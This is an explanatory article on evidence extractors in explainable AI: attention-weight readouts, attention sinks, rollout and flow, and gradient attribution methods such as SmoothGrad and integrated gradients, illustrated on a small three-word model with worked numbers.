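# Evidence extractors in explainable AI: attention weights, backpropagated gradients and surrogate trees

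## What an evidence extractor is

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of machine learning research that tries to tell people why a model produced its output, such as why a bank's model refused a loan or a hospital's model marked a scan as suspicious. Every explanation involves extracting data from the model or its behaviour and then interpreting that data. An evidence extractor is a method that does the first step, and the data it returns is called extracted evidence.

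Three very different extractors show how much the choice matters. One reads out attention weights, the shares in a weighted average that some models compute internally. Another backpropagates gradients, working backwards through the model to find how fast the output changes as each input value changes slightly. The third trains a decision tree, a kind of flow chart, to copy the model's answers. None of these results is an explanation until someone interprets it, for example by claiming that a large attention weight marks an important word, or that the model itself depends on the question at the top of the tree. Such a claim can be false even if every number behind it is correct.

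### Models, layers and access

In machine learning, a model is a function that takes numbers as input and produces other numbers as output. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, which are numbers that a training procedure adjusts until the outputs fit a set of examples. A large language model has billions of parameters. A neural network computes in layers, and each layer uses its own parameters to transform the previous layer's output. To process text, a language model splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, which is a list of numbers.

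A classifier's last layer produces a logit for each class, a raw score that can be positive or negative. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total, so the probabilities are all positive and sum to 1. Logits of 2 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.88 and 0.12, and so do logits of 5 and 3, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Many models also use softmax earlier in the computation, to produce attention weights.

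A decision tree is a different kind of model, made up of questions about the input, such as "Is the income above 30,000?" Each answer leads either to another question or to a leaf, which holds the prediction. A person can follow a small tree by hand, which is why it is appealing to train one to imitate a model that nobody can follow.

An explanation can be local, covering one prediction, or global, covering the model's behaviour in general. Attention weights and gradients are local because they change with every input. A researcher can still pool them over a dataset to look for patterns. A tree that imitates a model over many inputs is global, but a single path through it can serve as a local explanation.

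The extractors also need different levels of access to the model. Someone with query access can only submit inputs and see outputs, as a customer of a commercial service does. Full access adds the parameters and intermediate values. Reading attention weights and backpropagating gradients require full access, while building a surrogate tree requires only query access.

### A model with three words

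The extractors are easier to compare on a model small enough to check by hand. Take a vocabulary of three words, and let x_i be 1 if word i is present and 0 if it is not. There are then eight possible inputs, from 000 to 111. The model has six parameters: three attention scores, a = (ln 6, ln 3, 0), and three word values, v = (0, 2, −1). It first applies softmax to the scores and then takes a weighted sum of the values:

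α_i = exp(a_i·x_i) / Σ_j exp(a_j·x_j)

y = Σ_i α_i·v_i·x_i

For the input 010, where only word 2 is present, the scores a_i·x_i are 0, ln 3 and 0. Their exponentials are 1, 3 and 1, so the weights α are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, and the output is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. The absent words still take up weight, because e to the power 0 is 1, but they add nothing to the sum. The same arithmetic yields all eight outputs:

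| Input (words 1, 2, 3) | Output y |
|---|---|
| 000 | 0 |
| 001 | −0.333 |
| 010 | 1.2 |
| 011 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 0 |
| 101 | −0.125 |
| 110 | 0.6 |
| 111 | 0.5 |

We can think of y as the logit for "this review is favourable". If the logit for "unfavourable" is fixed at 0, an output of 0.5 corresponds to a probability of about 0.62. The prediction to explain is y = 0.5 for the input 111, in which all three words are present.

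### Extracted evidence and its interpretation

The vocabulary of extractors comes from a group around Matteo Rizzo of Ca' Foscari University in Venice. Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine*, and Rizzo et al. (2025) expanded it for a medical research journal. They describe a model M as a chain of steps, each transforming one set of features into the next. In a neural network, a step can be a layer. Training selects one function for each step from an enormous number of candidates, and very different functions can produce the same output. Their example is a classifier that tells zebras from salmon. It might rely on stripes and gills or on savannas and rivers, and its correct answers alone are not enough to tell which.

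An evidence extractor, written ξ, is any computational method that fetches information about the model, its input x, its prediction ŷ, or some combination of these:

e = ξ(x, ŷ, M)

An interpretation g then assigns meaning to e. The resulting explanation is E = g(e, x, ŷ, M) for a single prediction or E = g(e, M) for the whole model, and it should answer a "why" question that a user has asked. Rizzo et al. treat g as a hypothesis about what the model does with the quantities in e, and they require it to be testable. The usual hypothesis about attention is that a token's weight measures the token's importance to the output.

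Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024) make nearly the same distinction in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*. They treat an explanation algorithm as a statistic because it reduces a complicated function to a short vector, much as the mean reduces a dataset to one number. But they have a stricter standard for interpretation. In the Rizzo scheme, any meaning a person attaches to e is an interpretation, good or bad. Bordt and colleagues hold that a statistic has an interpretation only if it formalizes an intuitive idea and the link between the two is clear. They judge that attribution methods, which score how much each part of the input mattered, fail this standard. These methods are all presented as measures of importance but return very different scores, so they cannot all be formalizing the same idea.

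*GFGE* (Zhong, 2026), a framework, calls a computation's output "candidate evidence" and keeps "interpretation" for what a person does with it. This terminology is not settled, however. In *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, "explanation" means the algorithm, and its output is the "explanans".

The Rizzo framework adds a property of the extracted evidence called explanatory potential, ε(e), which is how much of the model's computation the evidence covers. Potential has breadth, the number of steps the evidence covers, and depth, how much of each step it covers. The full set of parameters of a linear regression has the highest possible potential because those parameters are the whole model. Attention weights cover only some of a network's steps.

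### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued for strictly separating the faithfulness of an explanation from its plausibility. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects the process by which the model reached its prediction, and plausibility is how convincing people find it. Neither guarantees the other. Rizzo et al. define plausibility slightly differently, as how well the explanation fits the user's understanding of the model, and they note that user studies can measure plausibility but not faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg worried about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a tidy explanation, and takes the explanation for the real basis of the prediction. In that case, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome.

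A user study can't establish whether an explanation is faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. People would do better at their task with this tool because highlighted punctuation would warn them of an error, but the highlights would contain no information about how the model decides. For similar reasons, Jacovi and Goldberg would exclude human ratings of an explanation's quality from any test of faithfulness. Someone who could judge whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation.

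The tests that researchers do use rest, by their account, on three assumptions:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process.
- On similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and their contributions are independent.

Surrogate trees depend on the first of these assumptions. The usual score for a tree is its fidelity, the rate at which it matches the model's outputs, and fidelity amounts to faithfulness only if matching outputs imply matching reasoning. The zebra and salmon examples already make that doubtful. Highlights and heat maps over words depend on the third assumption, which fails even in the three-word model, where adding word 2 to an empty input raises the output by 1.2 but adding it to an input that already contains word 1 raises it by 0.6.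 Jacovi and Goldberg do not defend the assumptions. They expected every method to fail a strict test eventually, because an explanation simpler than the model has to lose something, and they called for faithfulness to be assessed as a matter of degree, for a given task or region of inputs.

In their follow-up, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) examined systems in which one component selects words from a text and a second component predicts from those words alone. The prediction therefore uses only the selected words, but the selector might encode its own prediction in the pattern of selection, for example by picking words near the start for one class and near the end for the other. To test for such a signal, they trained a separate classifier on the pattern without the words themselves. For one system, it scored 69% on film reviews,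 where guessing scores 50%, and 41% on news articles, where guessing scores 25%. They note that this doesn't prove the second component uses the signal, but it could. So even when the extracted words are exactly the ones the prediction used, it may be wrong to conclude that their meaning drove the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg went on to restate faithfulness as an accurate account of the causal chain of decisions in the model, and the Rizzo framework uses that definition.

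### Putting numbers on the framework

Rizzo and colleagues suggest that one could score the faithfulness of a whole explanation by adding up over the steps that involve the evidence:

Φ = Σ_i ε_i·φ_i

Here ε_i is the explanatory potential at step i, and φ_i is the faithfulness of the interpretation at that step. Both must be above zero for the explanation to count as faithful. It is reasonable that a true claim about a small part of a model should score lower than an equally true claim about most of it. But the paper offers the sum only as an example and doesn't calculate it in any of its case studies. Anyone who tries to calculate it will have problems with both factors.

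For attention, the case study measures potential (ε) as the attention layer's share of the model's parameters. It does much the same for Grad-CAM, a gradient method for image classifiers. For SHAP, which scores features by looking at the model's outputs on altered versions of the input, potential is the share of possible nearby inputs whose predictions the method has sampled. In the three-word model, the attention scores are three of six parameters, so attention gets 0.5. A SHAP run that queried four of the eight possible inputs would also get 0.5. The two scores aren't comparable, because one is a share of the model's parameters and the other is a share of its possible inputs.

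The SHAP figure has another defect. Rizzo et al. allow the set of nearby inputs to be infinite. Any finite sample is then a zero share of that set, so by the framework's own rule no SHAP explanation could be faithful. Rizzo's doctoral thesis, *Reconciling Theory and Practice in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, counts subsets of features instead, which keeps the total finite. But the total doubles with each added feature. Thirty features have more than a billion subsets, so a run that sampled 2,000 of them would have a potential of about two millionths.

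A share of parameters is also different from breadth or depth. In the three-word model, the parameter v_1 = 0 never changes an output, yet it counts as much as v_2 = 2. The attention case also involves two steps. The weights come from the step in which the model averages its vectors, but the interpretation is a claim about the next step, in which the model turns that average into an output. The formula multiplies the potential and the faithfulness of a single step, and it is unclear from the case study which step that would be.

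The other factor, φ, has no fixed definition, and Rizzo et al. accept that different types of explanation may call for different measures. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) compare several measures, including two for explanations that name a set of important words. For comprehensiveness, the named words are deleted, and a large drop in the model's score counts as better. For sufficiency, only the named words are kept, and a small drop counts as better. They prove that these two measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders, and that each can also conflict with a third, infidelity, which is the average squared difference between the score changes predicted from an attribution and the actual changes.

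The three-word model contains such a conflict. Suppose one explanation of the output for 111 consists of words 1 and 2, and another consists of words 2 and 3. Deleting words 1 and 2 lowers the output from 0.5 to −0.333, while deleting words 2 and 3 lowers it only to 0, so the first explanation scores better on comprehensiveness. Keeping only words 1 and 2 gives an output of 0.6, while keeping only words 2 and 3 gives 1.0, so the second scores better on sufficiency.

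A bare list of words can mean that the prediction depends on them or that they are enough to produce it, and each measure tests one of these claims. Shanklin and colleagues therefore do not conclude that either measure is broken. They argue that the right claim to test depends on what the explanation is for. Their example is the notice that American lenders must send to people they refuse credit, where the law requires the "principal reasons" and so settles part of the question. This ambiguity is a gap in the Rizzo formula, because neither φ nor Φ has a value until someone specifies which claim g represents.

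The definition of an extractor is hardest to apply to the surrogate tree, although it lists "random tree approximation" as an example. Neither the two papers nor the thesis works through this example. A surrogate tree learns from the model's inputs and outputs and uses none of its parameters. Its potential would be zero if measured the way it is for attention, and the tree could then never be faithful. But if potential were measured the way it is for SHAP, a tree fitted to all eight outputs of the three-word model would have a potential of 1, the highest possible. The step-by-step φ_i is also hard to fill in, because a question such as "Is word 2 present?" corresponds to neither the softmax nor the weighted sum.

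A surrogate tree also doesn't fit neatly under the definition of evidence as objective information that stems from the model, because its shape depends partly on how many questions its builder allows and which inputs the builder submits. The thesis stretches the definition in another way by counting the reasons a language model writes for its own answers as evidence, though only in what Rizzo calls a weak sense.

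The separation of e from g still holds. Explanatory potential is more useful as a qualitative question about which parts of the computation an extractor accesses than as a ratio for comparing extractors.

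## How attention weights are read out

Attention is the step in which a neural network averages a list of vectors, and the attention weights are each vector's share in that average. To read them out, a researcher runs the model on an input and saves the weights. This requires no extra training, but a large model computes millions or billions of weights, and each one describes only a small step of the computation.

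### Attention in a translation network

*Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) added attention to a recurrent network, which reads a sentence one word at a time and updates a vector called its hidden state after each word. Earlier recurrent translation networks encoded the whole source sentence in one vector, and their translations got worse as sentences got longer. The new network kept one vector for each source word.

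It reads the sentence both forwards and backwards and joins the two hidden states at word j into a vector h_j. Before it produces word i of the translation, its own hidden state is s_(i−1), and it computes:

e_ij = vᵀ tanh(W·s_(i−1) + U·h_j)

α_ij = exp(e_ij) / Σ_k exp(e_ik)

c_i = Σ_j α_ij·h_j

Here v, W and U are learned parameters, and tanh maps each number to between −1 and 1. The first line scores how well source position j matches the next output word. The second line is a softmax, so the weights α_ij sum to 1. The third line computes the weighted average, which the network uses to choose the word. This is called additive attention because the score adds a transformed s to a transformed h.

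Bahdanau and colleagues plotted the weights as a grid of source words against translated words. When the network translated "European Economic Area" as "zone économique européenne", the large weights ran in reverse order, matching "zone" with "Area". They concluded that the weights show which source positions mattered more for each translated word. Brauwers and Frasincar (2022) made a stronger claim in *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning*, calling each weight "a direct indication of how important each feature vector is". Researchers have disputed this reading since 2019.

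Each attention weight applies to a feature vector rather than to a single word. Even in this early network, h_j contains information about the whole sentence, with a focus on the words around position j. A large weight at "Area" may therefore reflect information that came from "Economic".

### Queries, keys and values

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, removed the recurrent part and built a network around attention. This design, the transformer, underlies today's large language models. At each position, a layer multiplies the current vector by three learned matrices to get a query q, a key k and a value v. Queries and keys determine the weights, and the values are what the layer averages:

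α_ij = softmax_j(q_i·k_j / √d)

o_i = Σ_j α_ij·v_j

The dot product q_i·k_j multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. Vectors with more entries tend to have larger dot products, which would push the softmax into a range where training hardly changes its output. Dividing by √d, where d is the number of entries in a key, counteracts this.

Each set of three matrices, with the weights it produces, is called a head. The original transformer had eight heads per layer. A layer joins the outputs of its heads, multiplies them by another learned matrix, and adds the result to the vector that was already at that position. This addition, called the residual connection, preserves the old vector even if attention adds nothing to it. A feed-forward network then processes each position separately, and the layer adds its output too.

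A language model that generates text also has a causal mask, which sets the weight on every later position to zero, so each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens.

### Counting and pooling the weights

Researchers read out α_ij for one head in one layer. It is the share that position j's value receives when the head updates position i. Attention weights change with every input, unlike a model's parameters, which machine learning researchers also call "weights".

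A model with L layers, H heads per layer and T tokens yields L·H·T² attention weights. With a causal mask, L·H·T(T+1)/2 of them can be above zero. The smallest of Meta's Llama 3.1 models has 1,024 heads across 32 layers, and the largest has 16,128 heads across 126 layers (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025, *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*). A prompt of 1,000 tokens therefore produces about 513 million unmasked weights in the smallest model and 8.1 billion in the largest. The last position, the only one that predicts the next token, has about 1 million weights in the smallest model and 16 million in the largest.

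Researchers pool attention weights, most simply by averaging over heads and layers. Averaging can obscure a head that matters. If one head puts 0.9 on a token and seven others put 0.02 on it, the mean is 0.13. Taking the maximum would keep the 0.9, but it would also keep any large weight that a head puts on a token for reasons unrelated to the prediction.

Averaged attention weights can also reflect a token's position rather than its content. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (Dangal and Shakya, 2026) measures how attention falls with distance, averaging over all layers and heads. In a small Llama model, attention fell steeply over the first 40 to 50 tokens and then levelled off, but at exactly 100 tokens it jumped to 3.7 times its level at 5 tokens. In the sampling scheme, a distance of 100 could land on the first token of the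 text, which draws a large weight almost regardless of what it is. Dangal and Shakya excluded that distance from their analysis.

### What the weight multiplies

The three-word model from the previous section is a single attention head with nothing after it. When all three words are present, the exponentials of their scores are 6, 3 and 1, so the attention weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The word values are 0, 2 and −1, so the weighted values are 0, 0.6 and −0.1, which sum to the output of 0.5. Word 1 adds nothing directly to the output, even though it is the most important word on the usual interpretation of attention weights.

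Word 1 still affects the output because it takes weight away from the other words, but this effect can't be seen in the weights or the weighted values. If word 1 is absent (input 011), its exponential drops from 6 to 1 but still counts in the softmax. The three weights become 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, so the weight on word 2 doubles and the output rises from 0.5 to 1.0.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed a repair for the first problem. They rewrote the output of a head as a sum with one term per position:

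y_i = Σ_j α_ij·f(x_j), where f(x) = (x·W_V + b_V)·W_O

Here x_j is the vector at position j, W_V and b_V turn it into a value, and W_O is the head's part of the output matrix. The method reads out the length of the whole term, ‖α_ij·f(x_j)‖, instead of α_ij. To combine several heads, it adds their terms for position j before measuring the length, so that opposing contributions cancel.

Kobayashi and colleagues studied BERT, a language model from Google, using 992 passages from Wikipedia. Earlier researchers had found that BERT puts very large weights on the separator token that marks the end of a passage. Kobayashi and colleagues found that these weights multiply short vectors, so the separators contribute little despite their large weights. The rank correlation between the weight and the length of the vector it multiplies, f(x), was −0.69 for separators and −0.06 for ordinary tokens.

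The lengths also did better than the weights at matching words in a German-to-English translation model. With the best layer for each method, picking the source word with the largest weight gave an error rate of 29.8%, against 25.0% for picking the one with the greatest length. A dedicated word-alignment program, fast_align, scored 28.4%. These figures are for matching a source word to the English word the model had just received as input. For the word it was about to produce, the error rates were higher, at 47.7% for weights and 41.4% for lengths.

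However, the norm doesn't show the direction of a contribution. In the three-word model, the norms are 0, 0.6 and 0.1, which correctly puts word 1 last for direct contribution but doesn't show that words 2 and 3 push the output in opposite directions. The norm also covers only the attention step, omitting the residual connection and the feed-forward network, and x_j is still a mixture of tokens in every layer after the first.

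### Attention sinks

Many heads in large language models have an attention sink, a token that draws a large weight whatever it means. The sink is usually the first token in the text. Across 170 prompts, Barbero and colleagues found that 46% of heads in the smallest Llama 3.1 model put an average of more than 0.8 of their weight on the first token, compared with 78% in the largest.

Softmax seems to be the main reason that heads put weight on tokens that contribute little, because it forces the weights to sum to 1 even if a head has nothing useful to add. If the head puts its weight on a token whose value vector is close to zero, its output is also close to zero, and the residual connection passes on the current token's vector almost unchanged. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Google's Gemma 7B that puts its weight on the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise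 on the marker at the start of the text, which has the shortest value vector.

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves that sinks are necessary for a task in which a one-layer model must act only when a trigger appears. Any softmax model whose error approaches zero must put nearly all its weight on a fixed token, the sink, wherever the trigger is absent. With ReLU attention, which doesn't force the weights to sum to 1, a model can solve the task perfectly without a sink. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) describes a similar result in language models, where adding 1 to the softmax denominator, which lets the weights sum to less than 1, cut the attention on the first token from 65% to 3.3%.

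The causal mask helps explain why the sink is usually the first token. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out that every later position can draw on the first token, while its own vector takes in nothing from other tokens. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) traced how Llama and Qwen models make such a token easy to find. One or two early steps add enormous values to a few entries of its vector. Before each later attention step, the model rescales the vector to a fixed length, and those few entries far outweigh the rest. The rescaled vector is therefore almost the same whatever the token was, and heads can learn to direct their weight to it.

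Researchers disagree about whether models need sinks. Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks stop the tokens' vectors from blending together over many layers. When they changed one word in a Gemma prompt, such as "greatest" to "best", the change spread much further through the other vectors if they had removed the start marker. Small models they trained on 128-token texts had almost no sinks, but those trained on longer texts had many. They concluded that models need sinks to learn from long texts. Sun and colleagues suppressed sinks without making the models worse at predicting text, which counts against that conclusion.

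On either account, a large weight on a sink is weak evidence that the token is important. Deleting the first token and rescaling the other weights to sum to 1 can also mislead. If a head puts 0.95 on the sink and 0.03 on some word, rescaling raises that word's weight to 0.6, even though the head may be adding almost nothing. A sink can also carry information. *BOS Summary* (2026), which deals with models that process both images and text, cites an analysis in which the sink held global information that affected the output.

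### Tracing weights through the layers

Beyond the first layer, a weight on position j isn't a weight on token j, because the vector there already mixes several tokens. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways to trace the weights back to the input. Both start by averaging the heads in each layer into one matrix A and mixing in the identity matrix I to represent the residual connection:

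Â = 0.5·A + 0.5·I

Attention rollout multiplies these matrices together, from the top layer down to the first:

R = Â_L · Â_(L−1) · … · Â_1

Attention rollout treats each weight as the proportion of information that passes along a link. A token's score is the sum over all paths that lead back to it, where each path contributes the product of its link weights. Attention flow treats each weight as the capacity of a link, and a token's score is the largest total flow that the links could carry between it and the output position.

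Suppose a model has two tokens, two layers and a causal mask. In the first layer, position 2 puts 0.8 of its attention on position 1 and 0.2 on itself. In the second, it puts 0.4 on position 1 and 0.6 on itself. Averaging these weights with the identity matrix gives 0.4 and 0.6 in the first layer, and 0.2 and 0.8 in the second. At position 2, the rollout score is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.52 for token 1 and 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 for token 2. Rollout therefore ranks token 1 higher, although the second layer's own weights favour position 2. Attention flow limits each path to the smallest weight along it, so token 1 gets 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6 and ties with token 2, which also gets 0.6.

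Abnar and Zuidema tested the methods on a six-layer model that predicts whether a missing verb is singular or plural. They compared the final-layer scores with the effect of blanking out each word and with input gradients. They repeated the gradient comparison on a larger model that classifies film reviews. The table gives the average rank correlations.

| Score | Blanking out words (verb model) | Input gradients (verb model) | Input gradients (review model) |
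|---|---|---|---|
| Raw weights | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| Rollout | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| Flow | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.14 |

Both methods clearly improved on raw weights for the verb model. For the film-review model, however, all three scores had almost no relationship with the gradients. Flow also requires a lot of computation, which grows with the fourth power of the text's length, so doubling the text multiplies the computation by 16. *AtMan* (2023) rules out flow for large language models for this reason.

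Rollout assumes that the residual connection contributes exactly half of the total in every layer, however much attention really adds. It also leaves out the value vectors and the feed-forward networks. Because it doesn't use the model's output, it returns the same scores for every class, as *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes. Some variants, such as *GMAR* (2025), take the prediction into account by weighting the heads with gradients.

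Sinks make rollout much less useful for models that generate text. If every position puts an average of 0.8 on the first token in each layer, the residual correction reduces this to 0.4, and whatever reaches the first token stays there because of the causal mask. After ten layers, at most 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6%, of the total is left for all the other tokens. Rollout would then trace almost everything to a token whose values may be close to zero. Abnar and Zuidema tested only models without a causal mask. They warned that rollout and flow would favour early tokens in models that have one, and advised correcting for the number of positions each token can draw on.

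### Learning which heads to use

*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) tackles the pooling problem by learning how much to rely on each head, whereas a plain average treats all heads alike. In one example, Microsoft's small language model Phi-3.5-mini reads a report of an American football game and answers a question about the shortest field goal. One head puts large weights on the distances of the three field goals, while two others put theirs on seemingly unrelated parts of the report.

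Their method, AT2, gives each head h in layer ℓ a coefficient θ_ℓh. The score for a source s, which can be a token or a sentence, is:

score(s) = Σ_ℓ Σ_h θ_ℓh·a_ℓh(s)

Here a_ℓh(s) is the total weight that the head puts on the source's tokens, averaged over the tokens of the answer. To learn the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues took 2,000 examples and ran 32 ablations on each. In each ablation, they hid about half of the sources at random and recorded how likely the model still was to give the same answer. They then adjusted the coefficients until the scores predicted the changes in likelihood as well as possible. The 64,000 runs are needed only once for each model, because the same coefficients can be used for new texts.

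In tests on three models with eight billion parameters or fewer, AT2 predicted the effects of ablation better than averaged attention and a gradient method. It did about as well as fitting a separate linear model to many ablations of each new example. Coefficients learned from a general dataset worked about as well as those learned from the task itself. On questions that require combining two passages, using AT2 scores to remove unimportant passages improved the model's answers.

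These results show that attention weights contain information about which tokens a model's answer depends on. They don't show that an individual weight measures importance, because the ablations determine how much each head counts. AT2 also omits the value vectors and gives each head the same coefficient for every input. In the three-word model, which has a single head, the coefficient would multiply all three weights by the same number, which could reverse their order but not put word 2 first.

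All these methods need the attention weights, but the fastest attention code, such as the widely used FlashAttention, computes the averages without storing the full matrix of weights. Storing the 8.1 billion weights from the earlier example would take about 16 gigabytes at two bytes each. Cohen-Wang and colleagues instead recompute the weights they need from the model's hidden states. Even with this step, AT2 took less than half as long as a single run of the model and about an eighth as long as backpropagating a gradient.

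## How backpropagated gradients are turned into attributions

An input gradient describes how the output responds to tiny changes around the current input, but people usually want to know how much each part of the input contributed to the output. Some methods estimate these contributions by processing the gradient after computing it. Others change the backward calculation itself, so their result is no longer a gradient.

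### The backward pass

Backpropagation, which is also used to train neural networks, relies on the chain rule. If y depends on s and s depends on x, the slope of y with respect to x is the slope of y with respect to s times the slope of s with respect to x. If x affects y by several routes, the slopes along those routes add up. The model first runs forwards and stores its intermediate values, and the backward pass then multiplies and adds slopes until it reaches the input. One backward pass gives the slope of one output with respect to every input value, however many there are.

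In the three-word model, each x_j affects y by two routes. It scales the word's value, v_j·x_j, which gives a slope of α_j·v_j. It also changes the word's score, a_j·x_j, and therefore all three attention weights. Raising a score shifts attention towards that word and away from the others, so y changes at a rate of α_j·(v_j·x_j − y) for each unit of score. Adding the two routes gives:

∂y/∂x_j = α_j·[v_j + a_j·(v_j·x_j − y)]

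For the input 111, the gradient is (−0.54, 1.09, −0.10). If we hold the attention weights fixed, only the first route remains, and the gradient is (0, 0.6, −0.1), the same as the weighted values in the previous section.

Word 1 lowers the output only by drawing attention away from word 2. The fixed-attention version leaves out this effect, so its attribution for word 1 differs from the full gradient's. The full gradient also makes word 2 look more important, because strengthening word 2 draws attention to it.

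A language model receives each token as a vector, so the gradient for a token has one number for each entry in that vector. To get a single score per token, researchers usually take the length of the token's gradient or its dot product with the token's vector.

### Saliency maps and gradient × input

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used gradients to show which pixels affected an image classifier's score for a class. Near a given image I₀, a linear function approximates the score:

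S(I) ≈ w·I + b, where w = ∂S/∂I at I₀

In a linear model, a larger weight means that a pixel matters more. "Deep Inside Convolutional Networks" applies this idea to image classifiers by treating the gradient at each pixel as its weight. It takes the size of the gradient, using the largest of the three colour channels, and calls the result a saliency map. The paper tested these maps by using them to draw boxes around objects in a public competition. With five guesses per image, the method was wrong 46.4% of the time, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which had learned from examples of object locations. The classifier had seen only image labels, yet its gradients contained some information about where objects were.

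A saliency map has no signs, so it can't distinguish a pixel that supports the class from one that counts against it. It also ignores the pixel's own value. Multiplying the gradient by the input addresses both problems:

A_i = x_i·∂f/∂x_i

*Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes this product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. For a linear model, it is exactly the term that each input adds to the sum. In the three-word model, every word has x_i = 1 for the input 111, so the product equals the gradient. Removing word 2 should therefore lower the output by an estimated 1.09, but the actual fall is 0.625. The estimate for word 1 is much closer, with a predicted rise of 0.54 and an actual rise of 0.5.

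Gradient × input always assigns zero to an input whose value is zero. If an image format stores black as 0, the method will never highlight a black ball on a white background, even when the classifier recognizes the ball correctly. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) gives this example and adds that the multiplication can copy edges from the photograph onto a map that had none. The resulting map may therefore look sharper without revealing anything more about the model.

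### Averaging out noise

Saliency maps often look grainy, with bright pixels scattered over parts of the image that seem irrelevant. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that the gradient fluctuates too rapidly for its value at a single point to mean much. They added noise too faint for a person to see and tracked the gradient for one pixel as the noise increased. The gradient changed substantially, although the classifier labeled the image correctly throughout.

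Their method, SmoothGrad, averages the gradient over n noisy copies of the input:

M(x) = (1/n)·Σ_k ∂S/∂x evaluated at x + ε_k

Each ε_k is random noise from a normal distribution. Noise with a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the pixel range worked well, and using more than 50 copies made little visible difference. In a random sample of 200 images, SmoothGrad's developers judged its maps more coherent than plain gradients. They were judging appearance, and they acknowledged that they had no ground truth to compare with and that the grain in the plain gradients might accurately reflect how the network decides.

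### Saturation and integrated gradients

Smoothing doesn't help much when a model's output has levelled off, a problem called saturation. For example, the function f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x) rises by 0.993 as x goes from 0 to 1, but its slope at x = 1 is only 5e^(−5), or 0.034, because nearly all the rise happens earlier. Gradient × input therefore gives x a score of 0.034, about 3% of the change it caused. SmoothGrad, using noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, would raise the average slope only to about 0.056.

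Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed adding up gradients along the way from a baseline to the input. The baseline x′ is meant to represent an absence of information, such as a black image. Their method, integrated gradients, follows a straight line between the two:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + t·(x − x′))/∂x_i dt

With a baseline of 0, the integral for the example is ∫₀¹ 5e^(−5t) dt = 1 − e^(−5) = 0.993. It recovers the whole change because it includes the steep part of the curve near 0.

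In general, the attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. A program approximates the integral by averaging gradients at m points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the total within 5% of the true difference, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They recommend checking the total and adding points if the error is too large. For the example curve, their formula gives 0.874 with 20 points and 0.969 with 100.

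In the three-word model, with an empty input as the baseline, integrated gradients gives (−0.22, 0.93, −0.20). These add up to 0.5, while the plain gradients add up to 0.46. The path runs through inputs such as (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), in which every word is half present. The formula can be evaluated at such an input, but no text corresponds to it. In language models, too, the points between two token vectors are usually not tokens.

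Sundararajan and colleagues used the method to find faults in models. In a network that classified questions by the type of answer they needed, the attributions sensibly linked "how many" to numerical answers, but they also linked the name "charles" to yes-or-no questions. In a chemistry network, atoms with different neighbours received identical attributions, which led the researchers to discover that the network's design made it treat those atoms identically.

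Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how it is divided among the inputs. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that one equation with many unknowns has infinitely many solutions. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3), with a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, because x₂ is never the smaller of the two along the path. The Shapley value, which averages over every order of switching the inputs on, gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

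### Choosing a baseline

The choice of baseline can change an attribution as much as the choice of method. On the example curve, moving the baseline from 0 to 0.5 reduces the attribution from 0.993 to 0.075. Both figures are correct, but each measures the change in output from a different baseline. Because the formula multiplies by x_i − x′_i, a black pixel gets zero attribution whenever the baseline is a black image, as it does in gradient × input.

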